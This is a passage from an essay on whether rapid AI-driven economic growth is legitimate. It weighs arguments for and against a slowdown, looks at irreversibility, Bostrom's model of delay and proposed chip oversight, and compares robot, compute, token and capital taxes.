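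In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out organised resistance. In their account, each change tends to strengthen the next, and people mostly watch it happen. Jedlička expects conflict, like the machine-breaking of the Luddites in 1811–1812 and the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

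Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, but not that they win. He says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Recent strikes were more successful. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after striking for nearly five months, and Dorrell reports that American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they had demanded. Both groups could win because their employers still needed them. This supports the premise that influence depends on being needed, and it suggests that workers should bargain before automation is complete.

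Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could disempower people even if it improved gradually, so slower growth would postpone the loss of influence without preventing it. Their argument is mainly against replacing people, but speed makes the danger worse by leaving less time to build protections, such as the faster democratic processes they suggest or AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They regard direct limits on AI mostly as "stopgaps" and, like Erdil and Besiroglu, expect evasion and competition between countries to weaken such limits.

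### Social contracts drafted by AI companies

Some AI companies have proposed their own terms for sharing the gains. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance, and a tax on robots. Anthropic's ideas include sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power and help for workers who lose their jobs to automation. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall takes both sets of proposals seriously as policy research, but compares a social contract drafted by the companies to a "settlement offer from one party" in a negotiation that has not yet begun.

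Hall thinks lasting social contracts come from conflict between groups with real power. President Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal in the 1930s under pressure from strikes, a mass movement for old-age pensions and the populist senator Huey Long. The British welfare state followed a war that mobilised the whole population. The people who would lose their jobs to AI are not yet organised, and nobody knows how many there will be. Hall therefore doubts the public would regard an agreement made now as binding.

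His own example shows that who writes the first draft matters less than whether the public and its representatives can challenge it. Roosevelt's advisers were an elite too, but Congress could amend their plans, voters could remove the president, and strikers could demand more. OpenAI's proposals could become legitimate in the same way if a legislature debated, changed and adopted them. They would lack legitimacy if politicians considered only the options in the companies' draft, or if the companies used it to avoid stricter rules.

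Hall's preference for waiting is harder to defend if workers lose bargaining power as machines replace them, because they will be in a weaker position by the time they know what to ask for. Hall expects workers to gain influence, at least at first, because he thinks heavy job losses would provoke a backlash at the polls. Both could be right at different times. Displaced workers could have great influence while most people still had jobs and feared losing them, but much less once the economy no longer needed human workers.

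As a partial solution, Hall suggests agreeing now on commitments that take effect only if they are needed. For example, companies might promise to share their profits if measured unemployment rose past a certain level. Such a promise would protect workers, who would secure it while they still had leverage, and nobody would have to predict how many jobs AI will replace. But somebody would have to choose the unemployment threshold and the size of the payment, and the people who would depend on the promise should help negotiate both.

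Hall objects to the companies settling the terms on their own, but he does not argue for slower growth. He counts moratoria on data centres among the bad policies that a poorly prepared government might adopt in a crisis.

### Changes that later voters could not undo

People who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they can try to win the next one. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes a related point about AI systems, tracing democratic legitimacy partly to the public's power "to revoke consent" after a decision has taken effect. The last of the four arguments is that rapid AI-driven growth could take this power away:

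1. A decision made by or for today's public can bind later voters legitimately only if they are able to reverse it.
2. Rapid AI-driven growth could bring about changes that no later majority could reverse.
3. Neither the companies nor an ordinary majority today may therefore impose those changes.

The first premise is too strong. Jedlička describes how early choices become hard to reverse because people build so much around them. In 1846, for example, the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by choosing a standard distance between the rails. Changing it later would have meant rebuilding tracks and trains across the country. But nobody thinks Parliament wronged later generations by making a choice they could not cheaply undo, since they could still pass any other laws they wanted.

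A change is much more troubling if it takes away the power to make later decisions. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of human influence that would be "effectively irreversible", because people would no longer have the means to win it back. AI systems that escaped human control would have the same effect. The irreversibility argument is therefore less independent than it looks, because its most serious version holds only if people would lose their leverage or developers would lose control of their systems. Jedlička doubts that any such loss would be the same everywhere. He expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, some of which might change direction.

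Many other changes would be reversible to different degrees. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A government can close a data centre, but this is harder if hospitals have come to rely on it. Acemoglu and Lensman's example of schools that cannot give up chatbots is similar. For changes like these, irreversibility is a reason for caution, but it has to be weighed against the irreversible harms of delay, such as deaths an earlier cure would have prevented.

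Democracies have procedures for decisions that are meant to last. Amending the American constitution requires the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states. Scheuerman explains that the framers made amendment difficult partly to encourage careful thought. The irreversibility argument could justify a similar requirement for the most consequential steps in AI, such as building systems that might escape control. It is a weaker argument for an indefinite ban, because a large, well-informed majority might still choose to go ahead.

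The faster an economy grows, the more people build before they discover a mistake. Suppose voters need five years to recognise one, elect a new government and change the law. At 2% growth, about 9% of the economy would be new by then. At 30% it would be 73%, and most firms and jobs might depend on the arrangement that voters wanted to end. Slower growth would leave voters with less to undo, but it would not help if the mistake were a single event, such as publishing a dangerous open-weight model, because that would be just as permanent at 2% growth.

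## The argument that slowing growth has no better claim to legitimacy

Critics of rapid AI-driven growth say that nobody authorised it. Defenders answer that a slowdown needs authorisation too, since every restriction stops somebody from doing something they want. They argue that people are entitled to use AI unless there is good reason to stop them, that elected governments have chosen rapid growth, and that many people who have no vote on a delay would die because of it. They also doubt that anyone could legitimately hold the powers that a worldwide slowdown might require. Some would rather make institutions work faster than slow growth.

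### People who want to use AI

On this view, rapid growth is the sum of millions of purchases, investments and hiring decisions, each made by someone entitled to make it. A majority that wants to forbid these decisions has to show that they do harm. The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the name "permissionless innovation" for this presumption. Its opposite is the precautionary principle, which prohibits innovations until someone shows they are safe.

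The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, applies this reasoning to American state laws on AI. It measures the harm a rule does by the products and firms that never appear because of it. These losses are easy to overlook because the people who would have benefited never find out, while the victims of a faulty product can complain to their representatives.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley supports democratic control over the largest risks of AI but objects to some demands made in the name of democracy. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If residents voted on every new building, the Muslims would probably never get a mosque. Masley calls this "homogenizing" democracy, in which a majority imposes its idea of a good life on everyone. He contrasts it with pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different values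 some control over how they are governed without letting any group impose its values on the rest.

Masley thinks opponents of data centres similarly exclude part of the public when they say that no one is asking for the centres. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and so do half of web developers in one poll.

Majority votes also don't measure how much people care. Suppose a product is worth $1,000 a year to each of 25 voters, while each of the other 75 would pay $200 a year to be rid of it. A ban would win by three to one, although the users would lose $25,000 a year in total and the opponents would gain only $15,000.

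Supporters of a slowdown can reply that when a mosque opens, the Catholics lose only control over how their neighbours worship, whereas automation can take away the livelihood of someone who never bought an AI product. But ordinary competition can do that too, and few people think a shopkeeper should be able to veto a rival shop. Lost business alone is therefore a weak reason for a ban. The case for restricting AI has to rest on the scale of the losses, whether they are reversible, or physical danger.

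Masley accepts reasons of this kind. He thinks people have a right to demand interventions against AI's dangers that he would not normally consider, including limits on risks they never agreed to. On his argument, the majority's belief that chatbots are worthless cannot justify restricting AI, but the harm AI might do to people other than the user could. His argument also supports general limits, such as a tax on computing power, over bans on particular uses, because a tax lets users decide which uses are worth the price.

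### What elected governments have chosen

President Trump has chosen rapid AI development. In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he accuses the previous administration of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Trump rejected the idea two days later, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). At the end of the month he and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

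The 2024 Republican platform gave voters some warning by promising to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and to support AI development. But neither party asked voters whether they wanted an economy that doubles every few years.

An election is a poor guide to what voters think about any one issue. Suppose there are three issues and five voters, and each voter chooses the party they agree with on more issues. Three voters agree with party X on two issues and with party Y on the third, which is different for each of them. The other two agree with Y on everything. X wins by three votes to two, yet on each issue, three of the five voters prefer Y's position. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox, after the Russian scholar Moisey Ostrogorski.

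But defenders of the president's policy don't need to claim a mandate for it. Voters also elect people to deal with matters that nobody foresaw, as governments did when Covid-19 arrived. If an election gives a president authority to govern, not just to carry out a programme, he may choose rapid growth without having campaigned on it, provided he stays within his legal powers and voters can remove him.

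The limits of those powers are in dispute. Workplace Privacy Report, a legal blog, notes that the order followed failed attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has authority to override state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's and Musk's company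 xAI's lawsuits against it.

The claim that elected governments have chosen speed fits the president much better than it fits the states, whose legislators are also elected. Congress has chosen neither speed nor a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as divided and inactive on AI regulation. Companies need no permission to build AI, so they can go as fast as they like if a legislature does nothing.

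The conflict between Washington and the states has so far had little to do with slowing growth. Multistate.ai, a consulting firm cited by the Cato Institute, counted more than 600 AI bills introduced in the states in 2024. Fewer than 100 became law, and most of those ordered studies or dealt with faked images. The state rules most likely to affect the pace of growth are those on computing and data centre infrastructure. The federal order exempts them, according to *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

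Congress may soon settle part of the dispute through the FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democrat that would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to survive. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, according to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. If the new Congress voted to slow AI down, its mandate would be no clearer than the president's to speed it up.

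The slowdown advocates' best answer is that the authorisation argument works equally well for them. If winning an election entitles a government to pursue rapid growth, the next elected government is also entitled to slow it down. The argument is a defence against the charge that nobody authorised the present policy, but it isn't a reason to keep that policy.

### What delay costs people who have no say

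About 170,000 people die every day, and AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, where refusing the operation is also dangerous.

The philosopher's simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and with it a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, building it immediately raises life expectancy if

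(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Governments could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m*₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40 in the model), *m*₁ the death rate after success (1/1,400), *p* the initial risk of disaster and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. The wait that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

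*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no wait at all if this is negative. The formula gives these results:

| Initial risk that everyone dies | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

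If research achieves almost nothing, waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is very high. A short wait is enough if research works quickly. The formula also implies that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the initial risk. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, they should go ahead once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%.

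That number depends on a death rate that is too high for the near future. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, because deaths are spread evenly over time instead of being concentrated in old age. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Using that rate, the formula implies that people should wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%, although the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

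In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the finished system to study. In his basic model, the best delay is longer if people value the near future more than the distant future, and shorter if they expect life to be much better after superintelligence.

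The best delay also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a disaster and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks their interests favour a shorter delay. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore move faster. Older people in rich democracies vote in large numbers and can protect that interest, but a patient in Malawi has no vote on an American moratorium that delays a cure.

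But that patient has not agreed to a 6% or 19% chance of being killed by someone else's AI either. People without a vote bear the risks of moving fast as well as the harms of delay, so their exclusion is an objection to both policies. Bostrom's models also count only people who are alive now. Anyone who gives weight to later generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent them from existing. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

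Some of the supposed beneficiaries object as well. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom acknowledges that people's stated preferences may differ from what is optimal in his models, partly because people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

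Supporters of a slowdown also say they want only a short delay. *Introducing Plan A* contrasts an uncontrolled superintelligence in 2033 with cures for cancer in 2035. Growth under that plan would still reach about 85% in 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

At today's rate, 124 million people, about 1.5% of humanity, would die during even a two-year delay. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, a simple count of lives would justify the delay only if the delay reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% rather than 1% could easily accept the delay, but at 1% the reduction could never be large enough. The argument that delay loses lives is most persuasive against indefinite bans and against slowing medical uses of AI that carry no risk of extinction.

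### The powers a slowdown would need

Governments already have the power to impose taxes and to refuse permits for data centres. A worldwide limit on AI would need further powers, because somebody would have to find the chips, check what they were being used for and shut them down if necessary.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that governments would gain physical access to nearly everything people did with AI. Under the plan, at most 100,000 top-end chips would come with a guarantee that no one stored users' data. Another 100 million would offer a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would offer none. At those limits, about one chip in a million would be fully private, in an economy where people used AI to run businesses and political campaigns. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that nearly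 all the alternatives would make surveillance worse.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan by comparing AI chips to controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax must register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance but has not produced a police state. The essay estimates that similar rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the AI chip industry one of the most tightly regulated in America. It concedes that a ban on training new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom.

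The comparison with medicines is convincing for chip factories but much less so for data centres. An inspector who can read the traffic in a data centre may learn a great deal about what its users think, which counting pills would never reveal about patients. The essay answers that AI companies already monitor conversations. OpenAI staff, for example, debated whether to alert the authorities about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. This shows that people would lose less privacy than it seems, but it does not make the monitoring legitimate.

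Under the plan, the United States and China would set the limits together. *Introducing Plan A* describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would receive data centres, AI access and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. The two powers have about a fifth of the world's people, and only the United States holds competitive national elections. Anyone who objects that a few companies are deciding for eight billion people should find this arrangement troubling too.

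*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* adds that the plan's only procedure for deciding what to prohibit is a majority of countries, weighted by their bargaining power. Kokotajlo accepts that the structure is loose and invites better proposals, but argues that it would still be better than no agreement. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes the related criticism that inspectors and secure hardware can show a government what is happening in a data centre, but cannot give it the legal authority to intervene or a fair way to settle disputes.

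A slowdown that began in a crisis might rely on emergency powers, which governments are often slow to give up. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. Bostrom worries that a brief pause could similarly become permanent. The people in charge would rarely be very old or very sick, so each new group might have its own reasons to wait a little longer. An exemption for national security could also move AI work into the military, where the public would see less of it.

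Governments have already restricted AI without a settled procedure. According to Astral Codex Ten, the American government banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model over fears about hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after the company promised more safeguards. The essay describes the rules for such models as informal and still changing. If governments are going to stop AI systems anyway, a law specifying when they may do so would be easier to contest than a private understanding with a company.

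Slowdown advocates mostly accept that these powers are dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that its proposed treaty would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. It argues that a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that, without an agreement, one company or government would probably end up with far more power than any inspector. The plan aims instead for ten to fifteen companies in several countries with roughly equal AI.

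The strength of this reply depends on the forecast behind it. An intrusive treaty may be the lesser evil if AI is about to give somebody overwhelming power, but it is hard to justify if growth is merely going to be fast. How governments adopt the agreement also matters. A treaty approved by two thirds of the American Senate would have a much better claim to legitimacy than a private bargain between two presidents.

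Some slowdowns would avoid most of these problems. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads last only a few months.

### Making institutions faster instead

If technology outpaces the law, slowing the technology is only one possible response. The Cato Institute, which calls this the "pacing problem", concludes that governments should write fewer rules in advance and learn faster. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try new products with some protection from liability while officials watch for gaps in the law. Utah has one for legal services.

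AI could summarise evidence, draft laws and search draft rules for loopholes. *Introducing Plan A* describes an "ecosystem of advisors" that voters, politicians and journalists would use to predict what policies would do. If these systems proved trustworthy, people might agree sooner on what a policy would achieve, even if they still disagreed about whether they wanted it.

However, such tools would speed up only part of the process. Suppose a law takes two years, half of it spent on research and drafting and half on debate, negotiation and votes. If AI made the first half ten times as fast, the law would still take just over thirteen months. In an economy growing by 30% a year, output would then rise by a third before the law passed, instead of by 69%. But in an economy growing by 100% a year, output would still more than double.

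Public deliberation is harder to speed up. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members discussed abortion over five weekends from November 2016 to April 2017, and the country voted to lift its constitutional ban in May 2018. AI could have summarised the thousands of public submissions in an afternoon, but the members would still have needed time to hear from people who disagreed with them, and other voters would still have needed time to talk to their families. At 30% annual growth, the economy would have grown by almost 50% during those eighteen months.

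Forecasts take time to earn trust as well. An AI system can quickly build a record on questions that are settled within weeks, but a forecast about employment in five years takes five years to check. Until then, voters would have to trust a system that may come from one of the companies they are trying to regulate. Those companies could also use AI to write more objections and lobbying material, just as two sides in a lawsuit can overwhelm each other with motions.

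Governments could save time by holding the debate in advance. In one of Bostrom's models, people agree on a rule that a system can go ahead only if it passes safety tests, instead of fixing a date. Legislators could apply the same idea to growth by passing a tax that takes effect when unemployment reaches a set level, a trigger like the one Hall suggests for the companies' promises. Officials could then act within weeks on a decision that the public had taken years to consider. But the tests have to be informative, and those in Bostrom's model usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Governments also have to follow the rule when the result is inconvenient, and they cannot write rules for problems they have not imagined.

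Slowdown advocates reply that they also plan to make institutions faster. The AI Futures Project wants AI advisers too, but expects people to need years to make them trustworthy and learn to use them well. If that is right, growth might have to slow down before institutions could catch up. If AI advisers become reliable sooner, the same argument supports a shorter delay.

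## Taxes on robots, computing power and AI use

Governments could probably tax AI sooner than they could regulate it in most other ways, because tax offices already assess and audit firms. The US Senate can also pass tax bills by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists both as advantages of taxation. A tax can raise money or slow the spread of AI, but slowing it usually takes much higher rates.

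### How high a tax would have to be

Suppose a worker does a task for $40 and AI does it for $2. A 50% tax raises the price of AI to $3, and the firm still saves $37 by automating. To close the gap, the tax would have to be 40/2 − 1 = 19 times the price of AI, or 1,900%. The necessary rate rises as AI gets cheaper.

| Price of AI before tax | Price with a 50% tax | Tax that would raise the price to $40 |
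|---|---|---|
| $30 | $45 | 33% |
| $20 | $30 | 100% |
| $10 | $15 | 300% |
| $2 | $3 | 1,900% |
| $1 | $1.50 | 3,900% |
| $0.50 | $0.75 | 7,900% |

A constant percentage tax delays automation but does not spread it over more years. Without a tax, AI takes over the task when the price of AI falls below $40. With a 50% tax, the price before tax has to fall below $26.67. If AI prices halved every year, that would take an extra seven months. In general, a tax at rate *t* delays the automation of each task by log₂(1 + *t*) times the halving time, so even the 1,900% tax would delay it by only about four years and four months. If prices fell by 15% a year, as Sytsma assumes for hardware, the 50% tax would delay it by two and a half years.

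To spread automation over a longer period, a government would have to keep raising the tax rate. If AI prices halved every year and the government wanted the after-tax price to halve only every two years, it would need a tax of 41% after one year, 100% after two and 3,100% after ten.

Any rate below 1,900% raises money without changing the firm's decision. At 50%, the government collects $1 per task, compared with the worker's lost $40. At 1,500% it collects $30, and the firm still automates because AI costs $32. A tax can therefore fund compensation at rates too low to slow automation. However, a 1,500% rate would stop people from using AI for things they would never have hired a worker to do. Someone willing to pay $5 for a translation would buy it at $3 but not at $32. Governments could avoid this problem by taxing the $38 saving where it ends up, in company profits or in what people spend.

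### South Korea's tax credit for automation

A small tax can have a large effect when a machine is only slightly cheaper than a worker. The best evidence comes from South Korea, which in 2018 reduced its tax credit for firms that buy automated equipment. The credit fell from 3% to 1% of the investment for large firms and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized ones, according to The Korea Times (2025). It stayed at 7% for small firms. This made a $100,000 robot $2,000 more expensive for a large firm.

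*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) found that investment in automation fell sharply in industries where many firms had lost part of the credit. A later version, in the dissertation *Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026), reports that Korean industries installed 28% fewer robots relative to the same industries in Japan. Affected firms also reduced their investment in fixed assets by about 3% of total assets, compared with unaffected firms.

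The effect on jobs is less clear. Holtmann and colleagues found that firms with easy access to finance bought fewer robots and hired more people, while firms short of money simply invested less. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute that opposes robot taxes, points out that the average effect on employment in the study was not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that taxes can slow robot purchases than that they save jobs.

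A two-point change could hardly have had such a large effect unless many buyers were nearly indifferent between robots and workers. Firms with enough money made better investments after the cut, so Holtmann and colleagues conclude that the credit had led firms to buy too many robots. Other countries could also improve investment by removing tax breaks for automation, but taxing automation as well would not necessarily improve it further. Conversely, *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that firms in Japan adopted more robots when they were eligible for a tax credit.

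The Korean result is consistent with the worked example. In both, a tax affects adoption only for tasks where the machine's advantage is smaller than the tax. A robot tax could therefore slow adoption while robots were still expensive, but would lose most of its effect as they became cheap.

### When economic theory favours a tax on machines

The standard result in economics is that governments should not tax the inputs firms use in production. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that this holds if a government can tax all income, including pure profits, and all consumption at whatever rates it chooses. Suppose a worker does a task for $40 that a machine could do for $30, and a tax leads the firm to keep the worker. Society then uses $10 more in resources than necessary. The government could instead let the firm automate, tax the people who gain and pay the worker the full $40.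 If the worker found anything else useful to do, there would still be something left over.

Real governments do not have such precise taxes. An income tax depends on what people earn, not on whether a machine is about to replace them. A tax on machines can help workers whom an income tax cannot target, because it raises demand for their labour and therefore their wages. Taxing an input can also be justified if its use harms other people, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a corrective automation tax on this basis.

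Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) applied this reasoning to robots in a model where people choose an occupation when they are young. Older workers in routine jobs cannot switch occupations, so a robot tax protects their wages. Younger people expect robots and can train for other work. The best tax therefore falls to zero once the workers who could not switch have retired. This argument fits slow automation better than fast automation. If AI took over the new occupations within a few years, younger workers would also be unable to switch, and the next generation might have no safe occupation to choose.

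Costinot and Werning (2023) derived a formula for calculating the best tax on robots from their measured effects on wages at different income levels. For the United States, it gives a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. They also found that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising. In their model, technological progress is still desirable even though the government has only imperfect taxes.

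Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* that the government should subsidize AI at first. In their model, some people are suited to cognitive work and others to manual work, and the government can see what people earn but not which group they belong to. If it taxes the better-paid group too heavily, some of them will work less to be treated like the other group. A smaller gap in hourly pay weakens this incentive.

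In one model, subsidizing AI is best as long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, because AI competes with cognitive workers and so narrows the gap. Once AI has pushed cognitive workers' pay down so far that they consider manual jobs, more AI widens the gap, and taxing it becomes best. A universal basic income would not change either conclusion. The model shows when to switch from a subsidy to a tax but not how large the tax should be. It also assumes that AI competes more with cognitive workers than with manual ones, which could cease to be true if robots become capable enough.

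The tax rates economists have calculated are low. Lehr and Restrepo's tax on automation, the highest of those discussed so far, starts at 7.5% to 10%. If AI prices halved every year, a 10% tax would delay the automation of a task by about seven weeks. Taxes of that size make sense to help workers through a slow transition, but these models do not support taxes high enough to hold back an economy growing by 30% a year.

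### What each tax falls on

| Tax | What it falls on | Who pays | How officials measure it | How firms avoid it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Automated machinery | Firms that install it | Invoices and tax returns | Relabelling machines, producing abroad | Slows adoption where machines are only slightly cheaper than workers |
| Compute tax | Chips, calculations or electricity | Data centre operators | Chip counts, usage records, electricity meters | Building abroad, writing more efficient software | Slows investment in new capacity |
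| Token tax | Use of AI models | AI companies, which can pass it on to customers | Bills and cloud records | Under-reporting, running open-weight models privately | Raises revenue |
| Tax on capital or shares | Profits, wealth or ownership | Companies and their owners | Accounts and market values | Moving profits abroad, undervaluing assets | Raises revenue, but can deter investment |

A robot tax needs a definition of a robot. A welding arm clearly qualifies, but legislators would also have to decide about warehouse conveyors, cash machines and accounting software. South Korea avoided the problem by using a list of equipment eligible for its tax credit. Some proposals would instead charge firms when automation leads to layoffs. Firms could avoid this levy by not replacing people who leave, and a new company that had never employed anyone would owe nothing. A robot tax in one country also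 favours factories in others, unless it applies to imported goods.

**Computing power.** A compute tax could apply to the purchase of AI chips or to the number of calculations they perform. Large data centres are easier to inspect than thousands of workplaces, but a charge per calculation raises less from the same work as software becomes more efficient. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for token taxes, gives the example of a model that writes a website. If its developer halves the calculations needed, the tax also halves, although the model replaces just as much human labour.

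A tax on chips and robots could slow growth even if it never made human workers competitive with machines. In an explosively growing economy, machines produce more machines, so growth depends on how many new ones the economy can buy. Suppose it buys new machines equal to 40% of its stock each year, while 10% of the stock wears out. The stock then grows by 30% a year. With a 50% tax on new machines, the same spending would buy new machines equal to only 27% of the stock, and growth would fall to 17%. Reducing growth to 5% would take a tax of 167%.

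Those rates are high but far below 1,900%, and they are only illustrative. The calculation assumes that investors keep spending the same share of output on machines, tax included, and that the government gives the revenue to people who spend it on things other than machines. If the government used the money to subsidise data centres, much of the effect would disappear. Investors could also build in another country, so a tax large enough to matter would probably require an international agreement.

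Governments could tax electricity instead, which utilities already meter. Virginia's legislature has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centre electricity use. But meter readings don't separate AI from other computing, and electricity is only part of the cost of running AI. If it made up a tenth of that cost, a 50% electricity tax would raise the total by 5%.

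**Tokens.** A token is a short piece of text or other data, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge business customers by the number of tokens they use. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to that bill, which the AI company would pass on to the government. The tax would depend on where the customer is, so a company could not avoid it by moving its data centres abroad. Countries without AI companies of their own could also collect it, though the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

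Their version would do little to slow automation, because it exempts AI that businesses use to produce something else. A bank that replaced its call centre with AI would pay no tax on the tokens, while a person using a chatbot at home would. The exemption follows the standard economic result that inputs should not be taxed, and it protects investment. But it is hard to reconcile with Irwin and colleagues' general aim for robot taxes, which is to remove the tax advantage of machines over workers.

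Counting tokens is also difficult. The same sentence can contain different numbers of tokens in different models and languages, and some models produce reasoning that the customer never sees. An AI company could under-report its tokens or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the counts from outside the model. If that failed, officials would charge a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the model works. The first two methods still need research, so for now only the audits, which are the most intrusive method, would work.

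Firms could avoid a token tax by running open-weight models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would help to find large users. A tax on AI companies' revenue would be simpler to collect than a token tax, since companies already report revenue, but it would also miss models that firms run themselves.

Revenue from a token tax might not last. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect AI software to become so plentiful that its share of national income shrinks towards zero, while the share going to owners of scarce chips and robots grows. A 20% tax on income from AI software would raise 2% of national income if the software earned 10% of that income, but only 0.2% if its share fell to 1%. The price of a token also covers the chips that produce it, however,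 so revenue might fall less than their model implies.

**Capital and shares.** If machines did nearly all the work, most income would go to the people who owned them. Growiec and colleagues therefore think only policies aimed at physical capital would reduce inequality for long. A government could tax the income from capital and pay it out equally, or give everyone an unsellable stake in the capital. They suspect the tax would give owners more reason to hide assets, move them abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Both policies mainly share out income, but a heavy capital tax would also slow growth if it discouraged people from building machines.

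One argument for taxing capital is that automation shrinks the revenue from taxes on wages. The historical evidence is mixed. *Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2023) covers 19 European Union countries from 1995 to 2016. Before 2007, total tax revenue fell where robots spread, but both labour income and revenue from taxes on capital fell. After 2008, the effect weakened. The data cover industrial robots and earlier information technology, neither of which replaced most workers.

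Anthropic's 2025 policy paper, *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, describes a two-stage sequence of taxes suggested by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. While people still account for most consumption, a tax on tokens sold to end users could replace some of the revenue lost from taxes on wages without discouraging investment. The second stage, which most resembles explosive growth, would come if AI systems themselves used much of the economy's output, for instance to build more AI. A tax on human consumption would not cover that use, so governments might have to tax computing power, even though that would slow investment.

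### What AI companies and legislators have proposed

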